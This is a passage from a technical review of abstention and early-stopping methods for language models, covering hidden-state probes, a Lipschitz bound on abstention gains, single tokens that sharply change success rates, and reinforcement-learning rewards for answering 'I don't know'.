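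The baselines at a fixed token may also have been weak. On GSM8K, they were no better than random abstention, even at a rate of 0.7. But at abstention rates of 0.6 to 0.8, half of the first-crossing rule's abstentions on GSM8K came within the first 9 to 14 tokens. A good check at token 20 should have caught some of the same failures, since it has all the text that was available at token 14. One likely reason it didn't is that a probe for one position learns from only one hidden state per answer, while the first-crossing rule's probe learns from every token. Other work also suggests that hidden states are informative very early. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a probe on activations from before the first token predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did.

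### How much computing it saves

A model generates no answer tokens for questions that a prompt check drops, so such a check sets the upper limit on savings at a given abstention rate. The first-crossing rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as the prompt probe at an abstention rate of 0.1, and 92–95% as many at 0.9. If all answers were equally long, the rule would save about 6–9% of all tokens at 0.1 and 83–86% at 0.9.

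The rule saves a lot of computation because it stops early. On average it abstained in the first half of the answer even at an abstention rate of 0.1, and within the first 15% at a rate of 0.9. At the higher rate, the system uses little computation on the answers it abandons, but it also has little text to judge them by. Based on the waiting argument, it probably loses the most accuracy at this rate.

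Savings like these are especially useful when the fallback is another attempt at the same question. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) describes a system that generates many answers to each question and takes a vote. It completes a first batch of, say, 16 answers, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and stops later answers whose confidence falls below it. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) scores partly written solutions and drops the weak ones, which reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss in task performance. Stopping a good attempt may do little harm in such a system because other attempts can replace it.

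### Transfer, noise and toxic text

A probe trained on one of the two problem sets worked on the other without retraining. When Davidov and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and tested it on OlympiadBench, its selective accuracy was close to that of a probe trained on OlympiadBench. The gap was slightly larger when they trained on OlympiadBench and tested on GSM8K, but the transferred probe still beat every baseline. Davidov and colleagues suggest that the probe detects general signs of sound reasoning. It could also be detecting how hard a problem is for the model, which would transfer just as well.

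In the noise test described earlier, noise had a larger effect on OlympiadBench than on GSM8K, but the first-crossing rule still beat never abstaining at every noise level tested.

The method was also tested on toxic text. Qwen2.5 continued 500 sentence beginnings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and Claude, another language model, judged whether each result was toxic. With a probe trained on another 500 beginnings, the system gave no toxic continuations at an abstention rate of 0.3, while the best baseline needed a rate of 0.6. At a rate of 0.3 the system completes about 350 sentences, and finding no toxic ones in a sample that size is compatible with a true toxicity rate of nearly 1%. The results also depend on a single model's judgements of toxicity.

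### Newer models

Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 are small models from 2024. Today's reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so stopping early could save more computation. They also often backtrack, so an early sign of failure may be less reliable.

Bulut tested what these probes detect, using 128 competition problems, each with 256 answers by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A probe read the hidden states after only four tokens. When all the problems were pooled, it scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 85% of the time. For right and wrong answers to the same problem, the figure was 50%, which is chance, and it stayed at chance at every position tested up to 512 tokens. The probe recognised hard problems but did not detect whether a particular attempt was going well.

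A score can often rank right answers above wrong ones by tracking only how difficult each problem is. Bulut scored each of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score ignores the answer itself, but it still ranked right answers above wrong ones 87% of the time, which is within the 79–95% range reported for published probes.

Bulut also tested the Gemma-4 and Ministral-3 models, with the analysis fixed in advance. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens to a predictor that used only the question raised its ranking score from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible. In a follow-up on the DeepSeek-derived model, a probe trained only on differences between answers to the same problem reached 0.556 at token 32, a small but real signal.

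A score that measures a question's difficulty is useful for abstaining, since hard questions are the ones to skip. But the system could measure difficulty before writing anything, and then stopping partway would add nothing. Davidov and colleagues' results are some evidence against the idea that the score only measures difficulty, because their rule beat a probe that used only the prompt. Their test covers whole answers, while Bulut's covers the beginnings, and later text may be more informative.

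Other work disagrees about the early signal. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concluded that the signal remains when the sample is balanced for difficulty. Bulut replies that this study never compared its early probe with one that used only the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe 48 tokens into the reasoning, on answers that had not yet stated a result. The probe's ranking score was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens as text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so these figures are imprecise.

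The evidence that stopping early saves computation is stronger. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to abandon failing agents in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. The system checks the agent after each of the first six rounds. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the episodes that would have succeeded pass all six checks. The target covers all the checks together because each one can wrongly stop more good episodes. If two checks each pass 98% of the good episodes but reject different ones, only 96% pass both.

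Repeated checks saved at most 60% of tokens in the game and 55% in the shop when 10% of successes could be lost. The best single check, whose position Ruan and colleagues also optimised, saved 40% and 8% respectively. When only 5% of successes could be lost, the best savings fell to 45% and 42%. The models were again small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, though one came from the newer Qwen3 family.

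Stopping a reasoning model early so that it answers sooner has had mixed results. Ehab and colleagues report answers 20–60% shorter with little loss of accuracy on mathematics problems, including with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such methods on five reasoning models and eight benchmarks, and found that none was consistently best. The methods did worst on programming and factual questions. Nguyen and colleagues also forced the models to answer at random points, and found that answers switched between right and wrong more often than random sampling variation would explain. A system that abstains early faces the same reversals, which the recovery term measures.

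Shaikh ran the most direct comparison between stopping partway and checking a finished answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model could pass its task to a 7-billion-parameter one, either while answering or after finishing. At equal cost, handing over partway gave better results. However, the estimate of success separated right from wrong answers better as the text grew, so the savings from an early handover meant relying on a less reliable estimate.

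## When can the gain be assumed to grow no faster than the abstention rate?

For a system that decides once per case, a straight line already caps the gain over never abstaining, which is at most $\alpha r$ at a fixed payoff. Davidov and colleagues derive another straight-line cap for the first-crossing rule by assuming that no single token changes the chance of success by much:

$$|V_{t-1} - V_t| \le L$$

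Under this Lipschitz condition, each new token can change the value by at most $L$. The condition must hold for every prompt and every partial answer the model might write. If $L$ is 0.1, a value of 0.5 can move to anything between 0.4 and 0.6 with the next token. Any model meets the condition with $L = 1$, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

### The bound and its proof

Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of cases on which the system abstains before writing any token. The bound is

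$$J_{\text{first crossing}} - J(0) \;\le\; \alpha_1\, r + (\alpha - \alpha_1)\, L$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Write the gain as a sum of shortfalls, as before, with each shortfall measured at the moment of stopping. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, the rule stops 30 attempts at a value of 0.2 and 14 at a value of 0. With $r = 0.4$, the gain is (30 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.4)/100 = 0.116, which matches 0.736 − 0.620.
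2. Take the answers that the system abandons after at least one token. One token earlier the value was at least $r$, or the system would have stopped there. Now it is below $r$. The payoff lies between the two values, so the shortfall is no larger than the last change in value, which is at most $L$.
3. Take the cases on which the system abstains at the prompt. They have no earlier value to compare with, but a probability can't be negative, so their shortfall is at most $r$.

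Only the second step uses the condition, and it needs a cap only on falls that cross $r$ while the answer is unfinished. Davidov and colleagues give a finished answer a value of 0, because no reward is left to collect. Read literally, their condition also covers the drop to 0 at the end of an answer. An answer that is certain to succeed drops from 1 to 0 there, so $L$ would have to be 1.

A shortfall never exceeds $r$, wherever the system stops, so the condition improves on $\alpha r$ only if $L$ is below $r$. For example, if the payoff is 0.4, knowing that no token moves the value by more than 0.5 doesn't help.

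The bound is only an upper limit on the rule's gain. A prompt check would give the same gain from the abstentions at the prompt, so monitoring the rest of the answer adds at most $(\alpha - \alpha_1)L$. If $L$ is 0.02 and the system abandons half of its answers partway, monitoring adds at most 0.01 to the average reward.

### A value that moves in equal steps

Suppose every answer starts with a value of 0.5. Each token moves the value up or down by 0.1 with equal probability until it reaches 1 or 0, when the answer is complete and certainly right or certainly wrong. With $r = 0.45$, the first-crossing rule stops as soon as the value reaches 0.4.

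Five in six answers reach 0.4 before they reach 1, because the average value has to stay at 0.5 and 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. The system abstains on these and gets all the others right, so its reward is 5/6 × 0.45 + 1/6 = 0.542. The gain is 0.042, the bound is 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.083, and $\alpha r$ is 0.375.

A system that waits until the end abstains on the half it would get wrong and earns 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.725. Its gain of 0.225 exceeds the bound of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which applies only to the first-crossing rule.

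Changing the size of the steps shows what smoothness does to the first-crossing rule.

| Step size ($L$) | Abstention rate | Gain, first-crossing rule | Bound, $\alpha L$ | Gain, check at the end | Average tokens written, first-crossing rule | Average tokens written, check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.225 | 2 | 4 |
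| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.225 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.225 | 75 | 625 |

(The abstention rate is for the first-crossing rule. The check at the end always abstains on half.)

Selective accuracy is 100% in every row, but the gain in reward shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller and the values smoother. With tiny steps the rule always stops just below $r$, where abstaining and continuing have almost the same value, so the only remaining benefit is the tokens saved. With steps of 0.1, checking at the end uses 20 more tokens on average and gives 0.183 more reward, so stopping early is better only if the penalty per token is more than about 0.009.

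The bound also assumes that the system's value estimates are exact. Suppose they are always 0.3 too high. The system then stops only when the true value reaches 0.1, abstains on five answers in nine, and earns 0.694. Its gain of 0.194 is well above $\alpha L = 0.056$, because the true value can fall several steps below $r$ before the system stops. The system also earns more than it would with exact estimates, because it waits longer before stopping.

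### How small the steps can be

The value has to get from its starting point to 0 or 1 by the end, and this limits how smooth it can be. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, studied how to divide credit among the tokens of an answer during training. They proved that the expected squared changes in value add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(V_t - V_{t-1})^2\big] = V_0\,(1 - V_0)$$

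Here $V_0$ is the value at the prompt. The identity holds because the value is a martingale, so its changes at different tokens are uncorrelated. If no change exceeds $L$ and an answer has $n$ tokens on average, the left side is at most $nL^2$, which gives

$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{V_0(1-V_0)}{n}}$$

For a question with a 0.5 chance of success, $L$ must be at least 0.11 if answers average 20 tokens, 0.05 if they average 100, and 0.016 if they average 1,000. The walk with steps of 0.1 has exactly the minimum $L$, since its answers average 25 tokens and the minimum at that length is 0.1.

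Long answers therefore allow a small $L$ only if the value changes by similar amounts at every token. Zhao and colleagues found that most tokens have little effect. For each token in answers by Qwen3-8B-Base, they calculated the chance that two independent draws from the model would differ. The variance of the value at a token can't exceed half this chance. When they ranked each answer's tokens from most to least uncertain, the chance halved about every 11% of the ranking in correct answers and every 16% in wrong ones. If only 50 tokens of a 1,000-token answer change the value, the floor on $L$ rises from 0.016 to 0.07.

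The martingale property also limits how far a likely token can lower the value. If the model picks a token that had probability $p$, the other options had a combined weight of $1-p$ in the previous value, so the value can fall by at most $1-p$. A fall of 0.3 requires a token with probability at most 0.7.

$L$ depends on how randomly the model samples tokens. If a model always writes its most likely token, the prompt determines the whole answer. The exact value is then 0 or 1 from the start and never changes, so $L$ is 0 and every abstention happens at the prompt. A probe that reads the model's hidden states would only estimate this value, though, and its estimates would still change as the model writes.

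### Single tokens that decide an answer

Davidov and colleagues consider a small $L$ plausible for step-by-step reasoning because models correct themselves, with phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider". A mistake should lower a model's chance of success less if the model can undo it. They don't estimate $L$, and other researchers have found single tokens that greatly change the chance of success.

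The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a method for finding "pivotal tokens". It samples many completions of a partial answer, counts how many are right, and keeps splitting the answer until it isolates the tokens where this share shifts sharply. In one example, GPT-4o solves a problem from the MATH benchmark on which its initial chance of success was 0.31. With 529 completions sampled after each token, several single tokens changed the success rate by at least 0.2, which is more than six standard errors and so too large to be noise. The word "negative", which the model had a 0.31 chance of choosing, made success likely.

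The search keeps only pivotal tokens, so it doesn't show how common they are. The Phi-4 team also skipped questions with a success rate below 0.2 or above 0.8, where such tokens are rare. Pivotal tokens were often not mistakes, and some began a valid method that the model carries out less reliably than another.

In GPT-3.5, abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers were common on some tasks and absent on others. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for these changes by resampling answers from each token, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change was 0% for tracking coin flips, 27% for grade-school maths, and 63% for joining the last letters of several names. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where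 the model wrote "Mia Sara" instead. From then on it almost always gave that wrong answer. These shares don't directly measure jumps in value, since a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves the chance of success at zero.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured the chance of success directly by sampling 64 continuations from every token of 1,610 answers that seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters gave to mathematics problems. They call a token a cliff if the measured success rate falls there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise. They found 709 cliffs. At 80 of these the rate fell by more than about 0.5, which is too much for noise to explain, and every model had at least two such falls.

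Many of the smaller cliffs are probably noise. Even with the margin, noise alone produces a false cliff at about 0.3% of positions where the true success rate stays at 0.5, and Ko and colleagues tested every token. Depending on the model, 9% to 48% of the cliffs were tokens that the model had a more than 99% chance of picking. Such a token can't lower the true success rate by more than 0.01, but a fall must be at least 0.18 to count as a cliff. Ko and colleagues call these "deterministic" cliffs and found that training models to avoid them helped less than training on the other types.

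A second experiment gives more reliable sizes. For each wrong answer with a cliff, it sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. These are the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Wrong answers with a cliff | Success rate before the token | Success rate after it | Average fall | Share of all the model's cliffs that are "deterministic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
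| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 44% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 45% |

(The falls are from unrounded figures, and the last column covers all three problem sets in the study.)

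The largest fall is at least as big as the average fall, so $L$ is at least about 0.3 for the two larger Llama models. On a set of grade-school problems, the average fall for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50). At a payoff of 0.4, an $L$ of that size makes the bound hardly better than $\alpha r$. The averages are lower for models with many false cliffs, as one would expect if false cliffs dilute them.

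The earlier critical token of Lin and colleagues (2025) marks the point where the success rate has reached zero and stays close to it. We can infer little about $L$ from it, because the value may have declined gradually. Ko and colleagues compared cliffs with critical tokens by resampling wrong answers from just before each. Starting before the first cliff gave more right answers in 18 of 19 comparable settings, so the chance of success had usually fallen a lot before the critical token.

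### Does self-correction make the value smoother?

In the same data, Qwen3-4B's ability to correct itself didn't prevent large changes in its success rate during one answer to a competition problem. The rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to fix its arithmetic.

Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff, 32% were correct. The falls could still have been large, because an answer whose value has dropped to 0.3 should be correct 30% of the time.

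Self-correction may depend on single tokens. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that in two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, more than 90% of the steps that began with "Wait" were reflections on earlier work. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" and "alternatively" were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, which suggests that models often write these words when they have already made a mistake.

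Davidov and colleagues also cite Qian and colleagues (2025), who found that the information in a model's hidden states about the correct answer peaked suddenly at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Davidov and colleagues use this to explain why constant monitoring beats a single check. But if information arrives in bursts, the value probably moves in jumps, which is evidence against a small $L$.

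The choice of token may affect success less at the start of an answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows that, on grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same success rate with each of its 20 most likely first tokens, although their probabilities differed sharply and they led to different solutions. But $L$ is a cap over all tokens, so a smaller effect at one position doesn't lower it.

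None of these papers estimates $L$. Estimating it would be hard because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. With 64 continuations per token and a constant true success rate of 0.5, the largest of 1,000 measured changes would be about 0.3 by chance alone.

The average shortfall at the moment of stopping is also more useful to estimate than $L$, because the gain depends on that average. If one crossing in a hundred has a fall of 0.5 and the rest have falls of at most 0.05, then $L$ is at least 0.5, but with a payoff of 0.4 the average shortfall is at most about 0.054.

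### Smoothness in the abstention rate

A Lipschitz condition can also apply to the trade-off curve itself, with the abstention rate as the input. At a fixed payoff, total reward always meets one, because its slope $r - v$ lies between $-(1-r)$ and $r$. For any two abstention rates,

$$|J(\alpha') - J(\alpha)| \le \max(r,\, 1-r)\;|\alpha' - \alpha|$$

This holds no matter how badly the system ranks its cases, as long as raising the threshold only adds abstentions. It also holds for systems that stop partway through an answer, because they earn the same payoff wherever they stop. With the ten questions and a payoff of 0.4, the gain can change by at most 0.06 for each step of 0.1 in the abstention rate, and the largest change in the table was a fall of 0.055.

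The slope of selective accuracy has no fixed upper limit as the abstention rate $\alpha$ approaches 1. The slope is $(S - v)/(1-\alpha)$, where $S$ is the selective accuracy and $v$ is the accuracy on the cases that would be dropped next. It can be as large as 2 at an abstention rate of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If a system is certain to be right on 1% of cases, has an even chance on all the others and drops the uncertain cases first, the slope rises to 50 as the abstention rate approaches 0.99.

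| Abstention rate | Selective accuracy | Total reward, $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| 0.98 | 0.750 | 0.407 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.406 |

Accuracy hardly changes over most of the range of abstention rates, then rises by 0.25 over the last hundredth of the range. Reward falls linearly throughout. A smooth curve fitted to accuracy at a few abstention rates can therefore be badly wrong at high abstention rates. Assuming that accuracy is smooth is reasonable only up to a stated abstention rate.

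Reward can jump too if the payoff changes with the abstention rate. In their reward plots, Davidov and colleagues set the payoff at each rate to the estimated chance of success at the threshold, because the threshold would be correct for that payoff. With exact probabilities and a system that decides once per case, the payoff is then $v$, and the slope of total reward is $\alpha\,v'(\alpha)$, where $v'$ is the derivative of $v$. Both $v$ and the reward jump where the success probabilities have a gap.

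For example, suppose a system has a 0.2 chance of success on 40% of cases and a 0.9 chance on the other 60%. It earns 0.62 if it never abstains. At any abstention rate below 0.4, the payoff for abstaining is 0.2, so each abstention earns exactly what an answer would have earned and the gain is zero. Just above 0.4, the payoff jumps to 0.9, which raises the reward to 0.90 and the gain to 0.28, where it stays at every higher rate. The whole jump comes from the change in payoff, not from better choices about when to abstain. With a fixed payoff of 0.5, the gain would rise steadily to 0.12 at a rate of 0.4 and then decline.

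The gain stays below $\alpha r$ even across the jump, where $\alpha r$ is 0.36. So the gain never exceeds the abstention rate, but it can rise much faster than the rate.

Davidov and colleagues plot the gain over never abstaining against the abstention rate. They find that the gain rises and take this as support for the intuition behind their bound. But because the payoff tends to rise along this curve, the gain would tend to rise whatever the value of $L$. Testing the bound would require an estimate of $L$.

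The first-crossing rule can earn less reward when the payoff for abstaining rises. In the walk with steps of 0.1, a payoff of 0.40 makes the rule continue at a value of 0.4 and stop at 0.3. It abstains on five answers in seven and earns 0.571. With a payoff of 0.41, it stops at 0.4, abstains on five answers in six, and earns only 0.508. For a system that decides once per case with exact probabilities, a higher payoff never lowers the best reward, as shown earlier.

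### Smoothness from one input to the next

Work on systems that learn while they operate uses Lipschitz conditions for a different purpose. The conditions express the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar results, which lets a system apply what it learns from one case to similar ones. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward a system misses compared with the best possible decisions or the best rule in some set. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

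*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) uses the assumption to handle losses of unlimited size. In each round, the system sees an input, represented as a point in space, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or acts. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and the system sees it only if it acts. Earlier guarantees often assumed a limit on the harm from any one action, or a mentor who could step in. Liaw and Plaut instead assume that the reward for acting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and that it is positive at one known point, which represents familiar inputs.

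If the reward at the familiar point is 0.5 and $L$ is 2, acting can't lose anything within a distance of 0.25, and at a distance of 1 it can lose at most 1.5, so the system can act on nearby inputs with limited risk. The algorithm acts only inside a trusted region around the familiar point, and only where past results haven't shown that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the system will run for more rounds. Liaw and Plaut prove that the algorithm's regret is sublinear when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

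They also prove that an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of inputs from the familiar point is infinite. If every input's distance from that point equals the number of rounds, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because there is no safe place to experiment. The guarantee also weakens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, so it is most meaningful for inputs with few dimensions.

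In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (2017), Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues keep every loss between 0 and 1, so a single mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss. The problem is hard because the system competes with infinitely many rules, each a pair of functions, one that gives the answer and one that determines when to abstain. They assume that these functions change gradually from one input to the next. Their algorithm covers the inputs it receives with small balls and runs a separate learner in each, so the system applies what it learns from one input to others nearby.

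One part of the regret bound grows like $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants and other factors, this part is about 32,000 over a million rounds with two dimensions, or 0.03 per round. With ten dimensions it is about 316,000, or 0.32 per round.

The other part of the bound counts the inputs that lie close to the best rule's boundary between answering and abstaining. The bound includes this part because the loss can jump at that boundary, from the cost of abstaining to the loss from answering, even when the rule changes gradually. Cortes and colleagues use a constant cost of abstaining, but note that their results extend to a cost that changes gradually from one input to another. Such a cost could describe a person who handles the cases the system abstains on and finds some kinds harder than others.

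## What happens to the trade-off when a model is trained to abstain?

Raising the threshold of a fixed system moves it along a curve of accuracy against abstention rate. Training changes the model, so it can also shift the curve, since the trained model might answer more questions correctly or better rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. It might also just abstain more often, which would not shift the curve.

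### Telling a shift from a move

Suppose the model in the ten-question example abstains on two questions before training and on five afterwards, and its selective accuracy rises from 0.619 to 0.780. The original model would also have reached 0.780 with a higher threshold that dropped the five questions it was least likely to answer correctly. If the trained model instead reached 0.85 with five abstentions, training would have shifted the accuracy-abstention curve upward. Comparing the two models' accuracy at the same abstention rate therefore shows whether training improved the trade-off.

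Many models trained to abstain have no threshold to vary. They write "I don't know" on some questions, which gives one point instead of a curve. Researchers can still take the model from before this training, rank its answers by a confidence score, drop as many of the lowest-ranked answers as the trained model abstains on, and compare the two models' remaining answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers another way. Let $H$ be the share of would-be wrong answers on which the model abstains, and $F$ the share of would-be right answers on which it abstains. With $z$ converting a share into a position on the standard bell curve,

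$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well abstentions separate wrong answers from right ones. The criterion $c$ measures how reluctant the model is to abstain. Changing the abstention threshold changes $c$ but not $d'$, if confidence has bell-shaped distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies these measures to agents given some tasks they should carry out and others they should decline. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, $d'$ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more inclined to act but about as good at telling the two kinds of task apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found that adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations changed only the criterion, $c$, whereas supervised training on labelled examples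 changed both $c$ and $d'$.

### A reward for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to an abstention payoff of 0.5 when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

The experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining, guessing is never worse than abstaining, as in most tests of language models. Training with this reward nearly eliminated abstention.

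The table shows results for the open model Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. The first three numerical columns are per 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 53% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 59% |
| Three levels, abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 68% |
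| Three levels, abstention earns 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 74% |
| Three levels, abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 76% |

(R-Tuning is supervised training in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.)

TruthRL shifted the trade-off curve relative to the untrained model. Abstaining more can't add right answers, but the model trained with TruthRL answered 56.6% of questions correctly. The untrained model would have reached 56.5% even if it had correctly answered every question it abstained on.

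Some of that improvement comes from better answering, which the right-or-wrong reward also taught. Compared with the model trained on that reward, TruthRL abstains on 23.8 more questions per 100, gives 20.1 fewer wrong answers and loses 3.7 right ones. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this raises the average reward if an abstention is worth more than about 0.16. If the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward dropped 23.8 answers per 100 questions at random, its selective accuracy would stay at 60%. If it dropped only wrong answers, its selective accuracy would reach 79%. TruthRL reaches 74%, about three quarters of the way from 60% to 79%. Wei and colleagues didn't report the selective accuracy that model would reach by dropping its least confident answers, so their results don't show how much the abstention reward improves on an ordinary confidence threshold.

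How well the behaviour transfers depends on the task. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG alone and tested on other data sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, Llama trained with TruthRL and given no retrieved documents abstained on about 76% of questions. It gave 8.2 right answers per 100 questions, half as many as with the right-or-wrong reward (16.4), but its selective accuracy doubled to 34%. On grade-school mathematics the TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7% of questions and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the untrained model.

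R-Tuning transferred much worse. On the same mathematics problems, it abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, while the untrained model got 83.0% right. It was right on only 27% of the problems it answered, so it had moved to a much worse trade-off curve.

### Choosing the abstention reward

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the three abstention rewards in the table are equivalent to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the models maximized reward perfectly, raising the abstention reward from 0.5 to 0.75 would add abstentions on questions they had a 50–75% chance of answering correctly. The results fit this, since 63% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. Raising the reward from 0.25 to 0.5 should add abstentions on questions with a 25–50% chance, but only 13% of those abstentions replaced right answers. The model with the lowest abstention reward was therefore answering many questions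 it should have skipped. These are separate training runs, so some of the difference may be random variation.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But their main score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention counts as +0.5, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2.

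Zhang and colleagues found that the abstention reward gave poor control over coverage. They trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. At −1, where abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, and the models trained with higher rewards fell within a narrow range of coverage and risk.

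GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gives four wrong answers, which earn −1 each, and four abstentions. If an abstention earns −0.9, the average reward is −0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each abstention has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If an abstention earns 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The size of the abstention reward has no effect unless the group contains a right answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the advantages are likewise independent of the reward values in any group with two distinct rewards in fixed proportions.

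The same paper compares its own method, RLEC, which builds the required confidence into the reward, with RLCR, which rewards right answers and penalises badly calibrated confidence. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the two had similar risk-coverage curves, but RLEC could reach lower coverage, meaning it could abstain more often.

### An abstention reward that depends on difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, let the reward for abstaining depend on how hard the question is for the model. They estimate difficulty from the group of eight answers that GRPO already samples. If $p$ is the share of right answers among the attempts that did not abstain, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average. They set the value of abstaining to the loss avoided minus the gain given up:

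$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

| Success rate $p$ | Average reward for answering | Value of abstaining | Gain from abstaining, fixed reward of 0 | Gain from abstaining, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

A fixed reward already favours abstaining on hard questions and answering easy ones, with a break-even point of 0.5. Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult, but their formula doubles both incentives without changing the break-even point.

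Putting the formula straight into the reward changes the group's average and standard deviation, and so also changes the advantages of the other responses. Take a group with one right answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions, so that $p$ is 0.2. With the fixed reward, the right answer has an advantage of 1.98. If abstentions earn 0.6, that advantage falls to 1.34, so training reinforces a rare success less strongly. In a test of this version, accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. TIAR instead calculates the advantages with the fixed rewards, then adds $1-2p$ to those of the abstentions alone. In the example, this raises the abstentions' advantage from 0.54 to 1.14 and leaves the right answer's at 1.98.

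The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. Pan and colleagues tested both on AbstentionBench, where many questions have no proper answer because they are subjective or rest on a false premise. Their main measure, abstention F1, combines precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted) with recall (the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained). TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 data sets, about what chance would give, and they trained each method only once.

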